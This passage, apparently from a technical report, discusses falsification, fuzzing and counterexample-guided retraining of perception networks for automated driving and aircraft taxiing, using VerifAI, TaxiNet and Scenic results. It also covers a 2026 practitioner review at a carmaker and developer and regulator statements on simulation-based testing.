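| Counterexamples from cross-entropy search | 78.4% | 78.7% |
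| 250 images chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The first row overstates the gains because the test set consists of images that the original network got wrong, so almost any other network would do better on it. The comparison with cropped and blurred copies is fairer, and the counterexamples from passive samplers still raised both precision and recall by about 7 to 10 percentage points in that comparison.

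The error table made the process more efficient. When the sampler concentrated on the patterns in the table, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for plain random sampling. The last row of the table shows that 250 of these images worked about as well as 750 from random sampling.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle with random sampling. Collecting the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. They regard the increasing time as an informal sign that the network is getting better. That is reasonable for random sampling within this image generator, but it doesn't show how the network performs on scenes that the generator can't produce.

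### Varied images and similar ones

VerifAI offers three ways to choose retraining images from its error table. It can pick rows at random, pick the few rows that are most alike (four in the example), or use principal component analysis to generate new points. The 2018 experiments compared samplers, not these three options, so they don't show which option works best.

According to Dreossi and colleagues' paper on VerifAI, passive samplers are better for collecting varied images, while active samplers efficiently produce counterexamples that resemble each other. Varied images expose a network to many of its weaknesses, but perhaps to only a few examples of each, while similar images give it many examples of one weakness but may overstate how common that situation is.

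Cross-entropy search found the worst failures in the 2018 experiments. The original detector's precision was 37.2 per cent on its counterexamples, compared with 61.7 per cent on those from random sampling. But adding the cross-entropy counterexamples to the training set raised recall on the mixed test set by only about 2 points, less than cropping and blurring did.

The TaxiNet study shows the same trade-off in a closed loop. Fremont and colleagues trained three new networks from scratch, each on as many images as the original:

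| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random sample with more starts near the crossing and at the beginning of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the random sample, which required no analysis of the failures. Part of the improvement may have come from training the new network on the same range of conditions used in the tests. Performance no longer depended on the time of day, but the aircraft still had trouble where the other runway crossed.

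For the last network, the researchers changed the starting positions in the Scenic program. The stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 metres supplied half of the training images instead of a fifth, while the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres supplied a tenth instead of two-fifths. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it typically still strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the two other retrained networks.

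A guided search could have chosen those positions without anyone looking at a plot. Fremont and colleagues extended Scenic so that a program can leave some features to an active sampler and draw the rest at random. For instance, a program could draw two cars' colours from realistic probabilities and let Bayesian optimisation choose the distance between them. They ran a cross-entropy search on the first retrained network, starting from the original runway program. After about 1,200 runs, the search had shifted 95 per cent of the probability to starting points between 1,200 and 1,600 metres and nearly all the rest to the first 200 metres, the areas where the network did worst.

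The failures that the search found were not easy to repair. The researchers took the first retrained network, which met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs, and trained it further with 20 per cent more images. The figure rose to 85 per cent with ordinary images from the general program, stayed at 82 per cent with images from the distribution that the search had found, and fell to 73 per cent with images of the crossing alone. A set of similar counterexamples is therefore more useful for diagnosis than as the only addition to a training set.

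Even the best network failed in 14 per cent of runs, which Fremont and colleagues consider clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### What practitioners want

TaxiNet was a favourable case because the researchers had a simulator in which they could change every feature. Many companies have no such simulator. In *From Research to Practice* (May 2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues reported on their review with 21 practitioners at a long-established carmaker, including system architects, engineers and testers.

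Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving, and five rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. The two top questions, rated 4.4 each, were about end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. The practitioners wanted to know how this design changes testing and how to argue that the tests are complete. The highest-rated question not about end-to-end systems, at 4.2, was whether simulations are credible.

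Song and colleagues then selected 17 papers from 1,389 and presented each one's main idea to the practitioners. Sixteen papers propose ways to generate critical scenarios. The practitioners found most of them relevant, and these reactions bear most directly on fuzzing and falsification:

- **AutoFuzz**, the grammar-based fuzzer described earlier, seemed promising, but the company could not yet use it.
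- **CCTest** calculates the hardest situations that a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. The practitioners considered it highly valuable, because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit of what is safe.
- **MORLOT** uses reinforcement learning to look for violations of requirements. The practitioners found its scenarios hard to interpret and warned that a search for violations alone may produce unrealistic ones.
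- **SAFR-AV** learns from recorded drives which combinations of conditions occur together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners called it highly relevant and close to their own work.

One paper puts a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt. The practitioners also recognised this problem, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely. They were more doubtful about a method that changes individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image.

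The main obstacle to AutoFuzz was that many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot fully search or modify. A fuzzer must be able to move the pedestrian, and a closed-loop test needs new camera images if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. The same obstacle would stop a falsifier. Other barriers included the large number of features in even simple scenarios, the work of connecting several complicated tools to existing software, and the lack of a common framework for comparing methods.

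These opinions come from one company, and the practitioners judged summaries of the methods without trying them. The papers also did not include VerifAI. The review is still evidence that the infrastructure for changing scenarios can matter more than the choice between sampling and search. The practitioners' preference for realistic scenarios is a reason to build a good environment model, which either method can use.

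### Public statements by developers and regulators

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has used the word "fuzzing" publicly for years. Its safety report (Waymo, 2020) describes a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona. Engineers rebuilt the junction in simulation and created thousands of variations by changing the speed of oncoming vehicles and the timing of the traffic lights, to check that the car could still find a safe gap. They could also add pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. This is close to model-based fuzzing, with a real event as the starting point.

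Waymo (2022) later explained that it most often stages its collision-avoidance scenarios on a closed track and records them. Engineers then change the positions or speeds of the other road users in simulation to make an urgent evasive manoeuvre more likely. Deliberately making the situation harder is closer to the aim of falsification, but it does not require a temporal-logic formula or an automatic search.

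Regulators have focused on the evidence manufacturers must provide. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 and expects them to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and their tests must meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal behind the rules, which combines simulation, track tests and road tests with a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe.

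Assessors can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained in an April 2026 note on the draft that the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, its intended operating conditions and the safety case. An environment model could describe those conditions, and a falsifier could look for a violation of a claim in the safety case.

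Both uses depend on the simulator. A June 2026 amendment proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each of their simulation tools. The European Union's approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging simulation results, along with parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.
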